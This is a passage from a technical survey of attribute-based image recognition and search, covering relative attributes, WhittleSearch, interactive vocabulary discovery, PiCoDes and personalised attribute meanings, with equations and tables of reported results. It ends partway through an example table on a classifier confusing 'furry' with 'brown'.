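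Without attributes, none of the system's ten dimensions has a name, so a user who can see that the belly is yellow cannot enter that. Choosing a picture can also be ambiguous if one matches the bird's colour and another its shape. In *Learning Localized Perceptual Similarity Metrics for Interactive Categorization*, Wah, Maji and Belongie (2015) acknowledged that users can find it difficult or overwhelming to judge the similarity of whole objects. They restricted the comparisons to parts of the object, which again gave users some guidance about where to look.

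## Relative attributes and search by comparison, 2011–2015

Similarity questions let users compare pictures without naming a property. A few years earlier, researchers had begun to use comparisons that did name one. A *relative attribute* is a named property that one image can have more of than another, such as being sportier, furrier or more open. In 2011, Parikh and Grauman argued in *Relative Attributes* that yes-or-no labels are unnatural for many properties. They used photographs of three actors as an example. Scarlett Johansson is clearly smiling, Jared Leto clearly isn't, and Hugh Laurie has something like a half-smile. People are likely to disagree about whether Laurie is smiling, but they can agree that he is smiling less than Johansson and more than Leto. They may also disagree about whether to label a partly natural scene as natural.

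Yes-or-no labels can make different categories look identical. Parikh and Grauman described eight kinds of outdoor scene by six attributes, including "natural", "open" and "perspective". Yes-or-no values produced only four distinct descriptions, because streets, inner cities and tall buildings shared one, and coasts, mountains and open country shared another. Ordering the scenes by how strongly they show each attribute separated all eight. For example, tall buildings show more perspective than streets, and streets show more than inner cities.

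### Learning an order

For each attribute, the system learns a linear ranking function, r(x) = w·x, where x is the image's low-level features and w is a list of weights. It trains on pairs of images, which are either ordered (image i shows more of the attribute than image j) or similar (both show about the same amount). Ideally, w·xᵢ would be greater than w·xⱼ for every ordered pair and equal to it for every similar pair.

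No efficient method is known for finding the weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible. Parikh and Grauman therefore adapted a method that Joachims had developed for ranking web pages from users' clicks. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C (Σ ξᵢⱼ² + Σ γᵢⱼ²)

under these constraints:

- w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ for every ordered pair
- |w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)| ≤ γᵢⱼ for every similar pair
- ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and γᵢⱼ ≥ 0

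The first constraint requires the image with more of the attribute to score at least 1 point higher than the other. The *slack variable* ξᵢⱼ measures how far a pair falls short of that, and γᵢⱼ measures the gap in score between two images that should tie. The constant C sets the weight of these violations. Keeping ‖w‖ small widens the margin, as in an SVM, but here it separates neighbouring images in the ranking instead of two classes.

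A toy example shows the difference. Three photographs each have two features, whether the corners of the mouth are raised and whether the teeth show. In the labels, the broad smile ranks above the half-smile, which ranks above the straight face. The first pair differs only in the teeth and the second only in the mouth corners. Each feature therefore needs a weight of about 1 to produce the required gap, and the solution is very close to this when C is large.

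| Photograph | Mouth corners raised | Teeth showing | Ranking score | SVM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad smile | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half-smile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight face | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column shows the scores from an ordinary SVM trained with the first two photographs labelled "smiling" and the third "not smiling". The mouth corners alone give the widest margin between these groups, so the SVM gives the teeth no weight and both smiles get the same score. If the labeller had called the half-smile "not smiling", the SVM would have used only the teeth and given the half-smile the same score as the straight face.

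Slack matters when labels conflict. Suppose a labeller mistakenly adds a pair that ranks the straight face as smiling more than the broad smile. With the weights above, the difference is −2 when it should be at least 1, so the slack is 3 and the penalty is 9C. No weights can satisfy all three pairs, so the algorithm searches for a compromise.

Users could not compare the sizes of Columbia University's face attribute scores, but ranking functions are trained to give higher scores to images with more of an attribute. The ranking functions correctly ordered 89 per cent of held-out scene pairs and 82 per cent of held-out face pairs, compared with 80 and 67 per cent for SVM scores.

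Those accuracies depend on labels for whole categories. A colleague of the team ranked the eight scene types and eight celebrities by each attribute, and every photograph was given its category's rank, so every picture of Johansson counted as smiling more than every picture of Laurie. The test photographs showed the same eight people as the training set, so a ranking function could do well on "smiling" partly by recognising who was in the picture.

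### Classifying and describing images by their scores

With M attributes, each image becomes a list of M ranking scores. Parikh and Grauman fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in M dimensions, to the scores of each category that had training images. A new image x̃ goes to the category that makes its scores most probable:

c* = argmax_c P(x̃ | μ_c, Σ_c)

Here μ_c is the category's average score on each attribute, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix of those scores. The decision depends only on the attribute scores, so they form a strict bottleneck.

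A user can add a category without supplying pictures of it by comparing it with known categories. Suppose giraffes average 1 for furriness and rabbits average 5. If the user says that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits, the system sets the bears' average to 3. If the user says only that bears are furrier than giraffes, the system sets the bears' average above the giraffes' by the typical gap between neighbouring categories. It assumes that the new category's scores have the average spread of known categories' scores. For an attribute that the user doesn't mention, it instead uses the average and spread of all the training images.

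The experiments used 2,688 outdoor scenes and about 800 photographs of the eight celebrities, with 11 attributes for the faces. In most tests, six categories had training images and two had only descriptions. Relative attributes classified images more accurately than the yes-or-no method of Lampert and colleagues, even when all eight categories had training images. They also did better than the same Gaussians fitted to SVM scores, though the two methods were about equal when only three categories had training images. The Gaussians with SVM scores still beat the yes-or-no method, so some of the improvement came from how the system modelled categories rather than from learning to rank.

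The yes-or-no method was at a disadvantage because it gave some categories the same description. Among the faces, Scarlett Johansson and Miley Cyrus had identical values for all 11 attributes. A longer list might have separated them, but it would have required more labelling.

The system can also use the scores to describe a new picture. For each attribute, it chooses one reference image with more of the attribute and one with less, so that an eighth of the training images lie between each reference and the new picture. This avoids comparisons that are too subtle to see or too obvious to be useful. The system can also compare the picture with whole categories. The yes-or-no system described one scene as "not natural, not open, perspective", while the relative version placed it between tall buildings and forests for naturalness and between tall buildings and coasts for openness.

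Parikh and Grauman gave such descriptions to 18 people and asked them to pick the matching picture from three. Their first choice was right 48 per cent of the time with relative descriptions and 34 per cent with yes-or-no descriptions. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time, so three yes-or-no attributes barely helped people identify the picture.

### "Like these, but sportier"

In *Relative Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication*, Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) presented these two uses alongside two more, in which a person responds to the system's output. One was image search. Earlier search engines let users mark results as relevant or irrelevant and trained a classifier on those marks, so the engine had to infer what the user liked about a picture. A shopper who rejects a black shoe, for example, may object to its heel, its shine or its shape.

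In *WhittleSearch*, by Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, a shopper looks at search results and says how the desired item differs from them, for example "like these, but sportier". The system has already scored every image in the collection for sportiness, so it can apply the statement to all of them at once. It gives one point to each image whose score is on the requested side of the reference image's score. Images with the most points come first, and the shopper can comment on the new results. FaceTracer had accepted attribute words as queries and the bird systems had accepted them as answers, while WhittleSearch also accepted them as feedback on its results.

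In a hypothetical search for black shoes, a user points to a loafer and asks for a shoe that is sportier and less shiny. The loafer scores 3 for sportiness and 5 for shininess, so the search keeps shoes with sportiness above 3 and shininess below 5.

| Shoe | Sportiness | Shininess | Sportier than loafer? | Less shiny than loafer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoe | 9 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
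| Canvas slip-on | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Leather trainer | 6 | 6 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Loafer | 3 | 5 | No | No | 0 |
| Patent pump | 1 | 9 | No | No | 0 |

The running shoe and the slip-on have equal points because a shoe earns the same point however far it lies beyond a cut. A user who wanted something only slightly sportier can add "less sporty than the running shoe", which puts the slip-on first. Comparisons that set an upper and a lower limit can narrow an attribute to a small range, which a keyword like "sporty" cannot do. Counting points also limits the effect of a wrong attribute score. If the system overestimated the slip-on's shininess, the shoe would lose a point but stay in the results.

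### Testing the search

The team used 14,658 photographs of shoes with 10 attributes, and the scenes and celebrity faces from 2011. This time, workers on Mechanical Turk compared individual images. Five workers judged each pair, and the team kept the pairs on which most of them agreed. Comparisons were somewhat more consistent than ratings from 1 to 3. When the team split the workers into two halves, the majority votes of the two halves differed on 17 per cent of comparisons and 22 per cent of ratings.

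Labels for individual images also revealed a problem with the 2011 method. For "smiling", the order of the celebrities contradicted 23 per cent of the workers' judgements about particular photographs. Training on image pairs reduced the share of test pairs in the wrong order from 26.1 to 22.9 per cent for shoes and from 38.9 to 33.4 per cent for scenes, but increased it slightly for faces, from 28.4 to 30.2 per cent. Even the better ranking for each dataset put 23 to 33 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, and any search statement might rely on one of those pairs.

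For each test search, the team picked a target image at random and measured how closely the top 50 results matched an ideal order based on human judgements of similarity to the target. The table gives scores averaged over 100 simulated searches, where 1 is a perfect match. The reference images either all resembled the target or were an even mix of similar and dissimilar ones.

| Collection | Attribute statements, similar references | Attribute statements, mixed references | Relevant/irrelevant, similar references | Relevant/irrelevant, mixed references |
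|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Scenes | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Faces | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Attribute statements did much better for shoes and scenes. They worked well even when all the reference images resembled the target, whereas a classifier also needs examples of what the user doesn't want. For faces, marking a mixed set of pictures as relevant or irrelevant worked best. The collection had only eight people, so marking another photograph of the right person was a very strong clue.

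The simulation favoured attribute statements because it generated them from the system's own scores, so "shiny" had the same meaning for the simulated user and the system. The ideal order was also based partly on attribute scores. The test with human feedback was fairer but small, with 16 searches in each collection and one round of eight statements. Attribute statements did better for shoes and faces and about equally well for scenes, where workers seemed unsure what "perspective" meant. Attribute statements also helped after a keyword search had narrowed the shoes. In all these tests, workers could see the target image, which is easier than comparing a shoe with one the user only imagines.

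### Letting the system choose the comparison

Users don't always choose informative statements. One worker said that the target shoe was shorter on the leg than a boot, which is true of most shoes. *Compare and Contrast* (2018), a paper on predicting which visual differences stand out, notes that people naturally mention those differences.

Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2015), in *WhittleSearch*, a longer article, therefore added a version in which the system asks the questions, such as whether the target is shinier than, less shiny than or as shiny as a particular shoe. The first candidate for each attribute is the image with the median score. If the user answers "more", the next candidate for that attribute is the median of the upper half. The system chooses among the attributes by expected information gain, as the bird identification system did. Because it considers only one image per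 attribute, choosing a question for the shoe collection took 0.05 seconds, while checking every possible question took 656 seconds.

This version replaced points with probabilities, so a shoe scoring slightly above the threshold was treated as only slightly more likely to satisfy the statement than one just below it. When the team instead discarded every image on the wrong side of each answer, they eliminated the target in about 93 per cent of searches. Strict elimination had failed for the same reason with birds.

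With simulated users, the system needed an average of 12 questions to bring the target shoe into the top 40 results, compared with 21 if it always asked about the current best match. The figures were 10 and 21 for scenes, and 4 and 9 for faces. People took 6.4 seconds to make a comparison, slightly longer than the 5.5 seconds they took to judge whether two images were similar.

In live tests on 1,000 shoes, workers answered an average of 1.9 questions before a shoe very similar to the target appeared in the top ten, compared with 3.15 when the system asked about the best match. Progress was slower on a harder set of face photographs, one for each of 200 people. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer, such as which of two white people was whiter.

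### Explaining a classifier's mistake

The other new form of feedback came during training. In *Attributes for Classifier Feedback*, Parkash and Parikh (2012) had a classifier pick the unlabelled image it was least certain about and predict its label. If the prediction was wrong, a person gave a reason, such as "this image is too open to be a forest". The system then added every unlabelled image with an equal or higher openness score to the training set as an example of "not forest", so one reason could label dozens of images.

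Some of those labels would be wrong, because the scores contain errors and some real forests are more open than the rejected picture. A label the person gave directly always overrode one the system had inferred. Otherwise, Parkash and Parikh relied on the many correct labels to outweigh the mistakes.

The experiments used pools of 50 images and explanations collected from workers in advance. Explanations added little in ordinary classification, where the person also supplied the right label and so gave every category's classifier an example. They helped more when the person could say only that the prediction was wrong, and when a scene could have several labels. In many cases, the classifier reached the same accuracy with a fifth as many responses, although thinking of a reason takes longer than saying "no". Finding a good reason could also be hard. In 18 per cent of cases, no two of the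 five workers chose the same statement from a list of 12.

These explanations changed the classifier only through its training labels. The finished classifier could work from raw features without predicting openness, so a user could not correct an openness score at test time. In *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback*, Biswas and Parikh (2013) weighted each negative label by how likely it was to be right, instead of treating it as all-or-nothing. Their system also learned the attributes at the same time, so it didn't need a fixed list beforehand.

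### Better rankings from parts and learned features

The early ranking functions used descriptors of the whole image, although properties such as "visible teeth" depend on a small area. Sandeep, Verma and Jawahar, in *Relative Parts*, located 83 parts of each face and compared each part only with the same part of the other face. For images i and j, the ranking function received

Σₖ sₖ (xᵢᵏ − xⱼᵏ)

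where xᵢᵏ describes part k of image i, and sₖ is that part's weight for the attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training alternated between improving the ranking function and improving the part weights.

To avoid the problems of category labels, the team collected LFW-10, which has 10,000 labelled pairs of faces for 10 attributes. Their method ordered 81.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for the best version that used a whole-face descriptor. The method still reached 80.5 per cent when all the parts had equal weight, so nearly all the gain came from comparing mouths with mouths and eyes with eyes. Learning the weights added little accuracy but showed which parts of the face the ranking relied on.

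Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015), in *Deep Relative Attributes*, replaced the hand-designed features with a *convolutional neural network* (CNN), which learns its own image filters. The network gives each image a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that image i shows more of the attribute:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The training target is 1 if image i shows more of the attribute than the other image in the pair, 0 if it shows less and 0.5 if the two are equal. The network was pretrained to classify objects, and training on the pairs then adjusted all its layers. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. The middle column gives results for a linear ranking function applied to the CNN's features without adjusting them.

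| Collection | 2011 method | Unadjusted CNN features | Whole CNN trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 88.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| Eight celebrities | 80.6 | 84.3 | 94.5 |
| LFW-10 faces | 63.4 | 68.0 | 82.2 |
| Shoes, clear differences | 89.6 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| Shoes, subtle differences | 61.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |

On LFW-10, CNN features used without further training did worse than the part-based method, for which Souri and colleagues list 78.5 per cent. Training the whole network closed that gap, although another method that searched for the relevant region of the face reached 84.7 per cent. These networks still predicted named attributes, but they used learned features instead of ones computed by hand-written rules.

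### One order for each word

All these methods give each image a single score for each word, so each word ranks all the images in one order. That suits "high at the heel" better than "sporty" or "comfortable", since a comfortable boot and a comfortable sandal may have little in common visually. A single order also can't represent two users who mean different things by "formal". Yu and Grauman addressed the first difficulty by training a separate ranking function for each new comparison, using only similar training pairs. Souri and colleagues list this method's accuracy on subtle differences between shoes as 66.4 per cent, about five points above the 2011 method.

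A second limit is that subtle differences are hard to rank. Even the CNN's accuracy fell from 95.7 per cent on pairs with clear differences to 71.3 per cent on pairs with subtle ones. This may be partly because it was trained only on clear differences, but people also found the subtle pairs hard to judge. A ranking function nearly always puts one image ahead, even when nobody could see a difference. Training on similar pairs brings their scores closer but does not establish what gap is too small to notice. The 2015 version of WhittleSearch addressed this by estimating a separate probability that two images were equal, and Yu and Grauman developed a model specifically for barely noticeable differences.

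## Where the vocabulary came from, 2010–2015

A system can rank shoes by "formal" only if "formal" is on its list of attributes. Most designers wrote the list themselves or borrowed one, as Branson and colleagues did from a birdwatching website. Between 2010 and 2015, several groups instead tried to generate the list automatically or with a little help from users.

A good vocabulary consists of properties that separate the classes and that people can name. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, argued that these two requirements can conflict. An expert can supply sensible words, but the properties they name may not separate the classes in the image features. An algorithm can easily find a boundary that separates the classes, but that boundary may not match any word. One boundary in their experiments put elephants, lions,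 polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other, and people could not name the difference.

### Mining words from shopping websites

In *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data*, Berg, Berg and Shih (2010) collected 37,795 pictures of shoes, handbags, earrings and ties from online shops, along with the sellers' descriptions. After removing very common words, they treated every string of up to four consecutive words that occurred more than 200 times as a possible attribute.

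Many of these strings had nothing to do with appearance. To find the visual ones, the team trained a classifier for each string to separate pictures whose descriptions contained it from those whose descriptions did not. They ranked the strings by *visualness*, their name for the classifier's average precision on held-out pictures. For shoes, "front platform" scored 95 per cent, "stiletto" 91 and "running shoe" 86, while "supple" scored 46, "pretty" 41 and "appeal" 40.

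The score also depends on what sellers usually mention. The description of a black shoe often omits the word "black", so a property can be easy to see and still score badly. Parikh and Grauman thought the most obvious properties were the least likely to appear in text. For example, few web pages mention that televisions and microwave ovens are both rectangular.

To check the ranking, Berg and colleagues took the ten strings it placed as most visual and the ten it placed as least visual for each type of product. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw example pictures with and without each string, then applied it to new pictures. The team classed as visual the half of the strings that workers applied best. This split matched the automatic one for 70 per cent of the strings for shoes, 80 per cent for earrings and handbags, and 90 per cent for ties. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and these strings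 came from the two ends of the ranking, where agreement should be easiest.

Sellers also use different words for the same thing, such as "peep-toe" and "open-toe". The team therefore went down the ranking and grouped a string with an earlier one if its classifier added little new information. One group contained "stiletto", "stiletto heel", "sexy", "traction", "fabulous" and "styling". The classifier for "sexy" had apparently learned to detect high heels, much as the one for "attractive woman" may have learned to detect makeup. The team also tested whether each attribute depended mainly on colour, texture or shape. "Wedding" was classed as a colour attribute because many wedding shoes have similar colours.

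This method finds words that sellers use and classifiers can predict, but it does not check whether the words separate any particular set of classes. *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues, 2016) later mined attributes from web text and images using a deep network's internal activations instead of hand-designed features.

### Finding a boundary first and a name second

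Parikh and Grauman started from the classes. Their system takes images with class labels and repeats five steps:

1. It classifies the training images using the attributes it has so far and counts how often it confuses each pair of classes. It then selects a group of classes that it often confuses with one another.
2. It looks for the widest-margin division of those classes' images into two sets, moves each class entirely to the side that holds most of its images, and trains a linear SVM to separate the two sides. The SVM's boundary is a candidate attribute.
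3. It estimates whether people could name the candidate, and discards it if that seems unlikely.
4. It shows a person 45 training images, arranged from one side of the boundary to the other.
5. The person either names the property that changes across the images or rejects the candidate. If the person names it, the system adds it to the vocabulary and retrains the final classifier.

For example, a system whose only attribute is "green" might separate forests from cities but confuse highways with streets. It would then look for a boundary between highways and streets. A person shown pictures that grow more crowded from left to right might call the property "congested", a name workers did give to one of the boundaries.

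The third step treated each linear boundary, which is a list of weights, as a point in a space of possible boundaries. Parikh and Grauman guessed that the nameable ones occupy only a small part of this space. They fitted a statistical model to the boundaries that people had already named, and the system discarded any candidate to which the model gave a low probability. The system skipped this check until people had named at least three attributes.

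The collage in the fourth step is meant to isolate one property. The system divides the range of distances from the boundary into 15 intervals and picks three images from each. It chooses the images closest to the median in every other direction of the feature space, so little else should change from left to right.

The final classifier is a linear SVM that receives only the yes-or-no values of the named attributes, which makes the system a strict bottleneck.

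### How well the naming worked

The experiments used eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight kinds of animal, with either GIST or colour features. Eight classes form 247 groups of two or more, so the team could generate every candidate in advance and replay people's responses to simulate the interactive system. Twenty workers named each candidate and rated how obvious it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The team counted a candidate as nameable if its average rating was above 3.

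The model predicted nameability significantly better than chance for both collections and both types of feature. With the same number of questions to people, the full system collected more named attributes than a version without the nameability check and classified new images more accurately. A classifier that used every boundary, named or not, was more accurate still, so requiring names reduced accuracy.

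The discovered attributes also beat a list of animal attributes that cognitive scientists had written. For scenes, they beat a hand-written list when both used colour features, but lost to it when both used GIST, a descriptor designed to capture the properties on that list. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because it chose each attribute to fix its current mistakes, while the team added the hand-written attributes in random order.

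Workers agreed less on the names themselves. For the 50 most obvious attributes, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, and for the 50 subtlest, only about 6 did. Parikh and Grauman wanted to predict whether people could name a boundary, not whether they would choose the same name. Being able to name a boundary is enough for someone building a private vocabulary, but other users may not understand that vocabulary. Workers' answers for animals included "lonely", "sad" and "endangered", though a photograph can't show that a species is endangered.

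In most earlier designs, a researcher chose a word and trained a classifier to match it. In Parikh and Grauman's method, the classifier comes first, and one person then names it by describing 45 pictures. The classifier named "congested" may also depend on other things that changed across those pictures, and Parikh and Grauman did not measure how well it matched the word on new ones.

### Attributes of small regions

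A boundary based on whole-image features is of little use for telling apart birds that differ only in the colour of the belly. Duan, Parikh and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*, extended the interactive method to parts of an image. At each step, their system takes the two classes that its current attributes separate least well. It divides each image into roughly 100 to 150 overlapping regions and selects one region lᵢ in each image i to minimise

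E = Σᵢ φ(lᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ ψ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

The first term is low when an SVM can classify an image from the selected region. The second is low when regions from the same class look alike but differ from those in the other class. The system starts with random regions, then alternates between training the model and selecting better regions, usually for three to five rounds. In one example, the selected regions gradually settled on the birds' red heads. The system looks for five candidates at once and penalises overlap between them to avoid finding the same region repeatedly.

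Duan and colleagues chose which candidates to show people by assuming that a region is easier to name if it covers the same part of the object in every picture. They trained a small classifier on earlier responses to predict which candidates people would accept, based on the regions' sizes and positions. Workers then saw the regions highlighted and supplied a part and a describing word, such as "belly" and "white".

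The team tested the system on ten species of butterfly and on subsets of the bird collection CUB-200-2011. On the birds, the discovered attributes identified species more accurately than the expert list supplied with the collection. On both birds and butterflies, they also outperformed a vocabulary that was chosen only for how well it separated the classes and then had its unnameable attributes removed. As before, keeping the unnameable attributes gave the highest accuracy.

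Some of the names workers gave matched attributes on the expert list, so Duan and colleagues could check the detectors for those attributes against existing labels. They used equal numbers of pictures with and without each attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red eye | 83.3% |
| Yellow belly | 72.5% |
| Blue wing | 71.2% |
| Spotted wing | 67.2% |
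| White crown | 61.7% |
| Orange leg | 60.3% |

The "orange leg" detector was wrong about 40 per cent of the time, so its output would be a poor description of the bird.

*Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes* (2012) points out that both interactive methods assume an explicit feature space. They can propose only properties that their chosen features can separate, so they may never propose some properties that anyone could name.

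### PiCoDes: learning the code without names

If a system only has to be accurate, it can skip the naming step. PiCoDes, the image codes introduced by Bergamo and colleagues, describe a picture by a short list of bits that need not correspond to any word. Like classemes, each bit is the output of a pre-trained classifier, but the training procedure chooses what the classifier should detect. For an image with low-level features x, bit c is

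h_c(x) = 1 if a_c·x > 0, and 0 otherwise

where a_c is a list of learned weights. Training also involves one linear SVM for each of K training classes, which sees only the bits. Bergamo and colleagues chose the bits and the SVMs together to minimise

Σₖ [ ½‖wₖ‖² + (λ/N) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢₖ (bₖ + wₖ·h(xᵢ)) ) ]

Here wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant of the SVM for class k, N is the number of training images, and yᵢₖ is 1 if image i belongs to class k and −1 otherwise. The function ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) is zero when the SVM is right by a margin of at least 1, and grows as the margin falls below 1. λ sets how much errors count relative to keeping the weights small. A set of bits is therefore good if linear classifiers can use it to recognise the training classes.

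No known method efficiently finds the best bits and SVMs together, so training alternates between two steps. One step trains the SVMs in the ordinary way with the bits fixed. The other fixes the SVMs and improves one bit at a time, computing the total error for each training image with that bit set to 1 and with it set to 0. Suppose the error for one image is 0.4 with a 1 and 1.1 with a 0, while for another it is 0.9 with a 1 and 0.8 with a 0. The first image should get a 1, and the wrong bit would add 0.7 to the error. The second should get a 0, but the wrong bit would add only 0.1. Learning the bit is then a two-class problem in which some mistakes matter more than others. This problem is still hard to solve exactly, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound on the weighted error, which standard SVM software can handle.

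### What the comparison with classemes isolates

To compare classemes fairly with PiCoDes, Bergamo and colleagues retrained classemes using the same low-level features and the same 79,770 images. The images came from 2,659 ImageNet categories, none of which shared a name with a test category. They then trained linear SVMs on each code to recognise the Caltech-256 categories, with ten examples per category. PiCoDes were more accurate at every length from 128 to 2,048 bits. At 512 bits they reached 22.41 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.4 per cent for classemes trained on five times as many images.

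This advantage came from what each bit was trained to do, not from better features or cleaner pictures. Each classeme had to recognise one category, and the team had to discard many classemes to shorten the code. PiCoDes instead learned a code of the required length from the start, and each bit could group categories in any way that helped the other bits.

The experiment does not show that names themselves reduce accuracy, because PiCoDes also differed from classemes in training its bits jointly. Its output bits had no names, but its training labels were still 2,659 classes that people had named.

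At 2,048 bits, PiCoDes reached 30.5 per cent, and LP-β, the slow classifier behind the original classemes, reached 29.7 per cent. The code took up about a hundredth of the storage. But PiCoDes was trained on the ImageNet pictures, while LP-β was trained only on the Caltech-256 examples, so extra training data may account for the small lead.

Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth (2012) also used unnamed codes but relaxed the use of categories further. In *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes*, they gave each image its own code instead of requiring all images of a class to share one. Their method separates the categories unless there is strong visual evidence against doing so, which means an unusual-looking chair can have some bits that differ from those of other chairs. They reported state-of-the-art results on Caltech-256 with only 128 dimensions.

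### Whether unnamed bits mean anything to people

A bit without a name might still correspond to something people can see. Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016) tested this on five kinds of 32-bit code in *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*. They showed university staff and students two sets of images, one for each value of a bit, and asked whether the sets represented a consistent visual concept. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for Farhadi and colleagues' object collection and for a collection of scenes.

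| Code | How it chooses the bits | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Random boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative quantization | Fits the overall spread of the data | 20 | 22 |
| Spectral hashing | Gives similar images similar codes | 34 | 25 |
| Rastegari and colleagues' code | Separates categories, with exceptions | 32 | 30 |
| PiCoDes | Separates categories | 71 | 43 |

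The code trained most directly to separate categories also made the most sense to people. This suggests that separating categories and making sense to people conflict less than Parikh and Grauman feared, at least for human categories. Spectral hashing, which doesn't use category labels, did about as well as Rastegari and colleagues' code, so the labels don't fully explain the result.

These figures are rough because the study collected just over 100 responses, each covering eight bits, or only a few judgements per bit. Participants also had to say only whether they saw a concept, not name it, so the test was easier to pass than the naming task. Even so, on average, more than half of the PiCoDes bits for scenes failed it.

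### One word, several meanings

People may use the same familiar word for different visual properties. Kovashka and Grauman (2013), in *Attribute Adaptation for Personalized Image Search*, found a shoe that five people confidently called formal and five others confidently called not formal. Researchers usually took a majority vote on such pictures or discarded them. Kovashka and Grauman instead trained a general classifier on many people's labels, then adjusted it to fit one user's labels while keeping its weights close to their original values.

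The system could also learn from a user's searches without asking for more labels. If the user said the desired shoe was more formal than shoe A but less formal than shoe B, the system could infer that this user considered B more formal than A.

Lad, Romera Paredes and colleagues argued in *Knowing Who to Listen To* (2016) that one general model limits how far the system can adapt. They trained 50 or 100 models per attribute, each on a different random selection of categories, and used the ones that best matched a user's labels. This worked better than adjusting a single model, but the test included only ten users for shoes and five for scenes.

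Both methods treat each user separately. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, looked for groups of people who use a word in the same way, and called each group's meaning a *shade*. They chose 12 words whose meanings seemed likely to vary, including "open", "ornate" and "comfortable" for shoes and "cluttered" and "rustic" for scenes. For each word, an average of 195 workers read a dictionary definition, without example pictures, and labelled 50 images each.

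The labels for one word form a table with a row for each worker and a column for each image. About 80 per cent of the table is empty, because no worker saw every image. The method explains the known labels by giving every worker i and image j a short list of numbers, Aᵢ and Iⱼ, so that

Lᵢⱼ ≈ Aᵢ·Iⱼ

where Lᵢⱼ is 1 if worker i said that image j had the property and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case with two numbers, the first might represent an open toe and the second an open heel. A peep-toe shoe would have (1, 0) and a backless clog (0, 1). A worker who judges openness by the toe would also have (1, 0), which gives 1 for the peep-toe shoe and 0 for the clog. The real system used 50 numbers and learned them from the labels alone, so none of them came with a name.

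A clustering algorithm then grouped workers with similar lists, and an automatic rule set the number of groups for each word, between 5 and 10. For each group, the system adjusted the general classifier to fit the labels that the group's members agreed on. The table shows how accurately four kinds of classifier predicted individual workers' labels, with about ten training labels from each worker.

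| Attribute | General classifier | One worker's labels only | Adjusted to the worker | Adjusted to the worker's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (shoes) | 66.5 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Ornate | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| Brown | 69.5 | 61.9 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Modern | 51.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Rustic | 66.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

The group classifiers were the most accurate for all 12 words. They could use other people's labels without averaging over different meanings of a word. For "brown", adjusting the classifier to one worker made it worse than the general version, presumably because ten labels were too noisy. Grouping workers using Rastegari and colleagues' unnamed codes raised the average only to 65.8 per cent. Those codes group pictures that look similar overall, whereas people may judge openness by a small part of the shoe.

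The gains carried over to search but were modest. For queries that combined two attributes, such as "ornate" and "formal", the group classifiers matched the user's judgement of both attributes for 53.3 per cent of images, compared with 50.1 per cent for the general classifiers.

Workers had also explained some of their labels, and the team used these explanations to interpret the groups afterwards. One group called shoes ornate because of straps and buckles, and another because of patterns and texture. One group used "brown" mostly for chocolate-coloured shoes, while another also used it for lighter, golden ones. Some people counted a large room as an open area, while others did not because it had walls.

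The shades have no names. Kovashka and Grauman found that people could easily explain one picture by pointing to a buckle or a bow, but were worse at describing everything their group meant by "ornate". A user therefore cannot pick the right shade from a list of definitions, and has to label some pictures so the system can find the matching group.

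## Attribute classifiers that learned the wrong property, 2009–2016

People disagree about what "ornate" means, but a classifier can learn the wrong property even when everyone who labelled its training pictures agreed. Classemes could still use the scores from such a classifier, because the scores only had to be useful for recognising something else. In search they are a serious fault, since a shopper who asks for "pointy-toed" shoes could be shown black ones instead.

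### How "furry" can become "brown"

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, illustrated the problem with five pictures. The first three have an attribute that the last two lack, and the reader has to guess which one. "Furry" fits, but so do "brown", "has ears" and "land-dwelling". The same ambiguity arises when training a classifier, because any direction in feature space that separates positive from negative examples fits the training labels, and with hundreds of features there are usually many such directions.

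In the invented example below, an SVM learns "furry" from four pictures in which every furry animal is brown. It then labels two pictures in which fur and colour don't coincide. Both features run from 0 to 10.

| Picture | Used for | Furry? | Brownness | Hair texture | SVM score | SVM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear | Training | Yes | 9 | 6 | 1.00 | Furry |
| Otter | Training | Yes | 9 | 7 | 1.06 | Furry |
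| Elephant | Training | No | 1 | 4 | −1.00 | Not furry |
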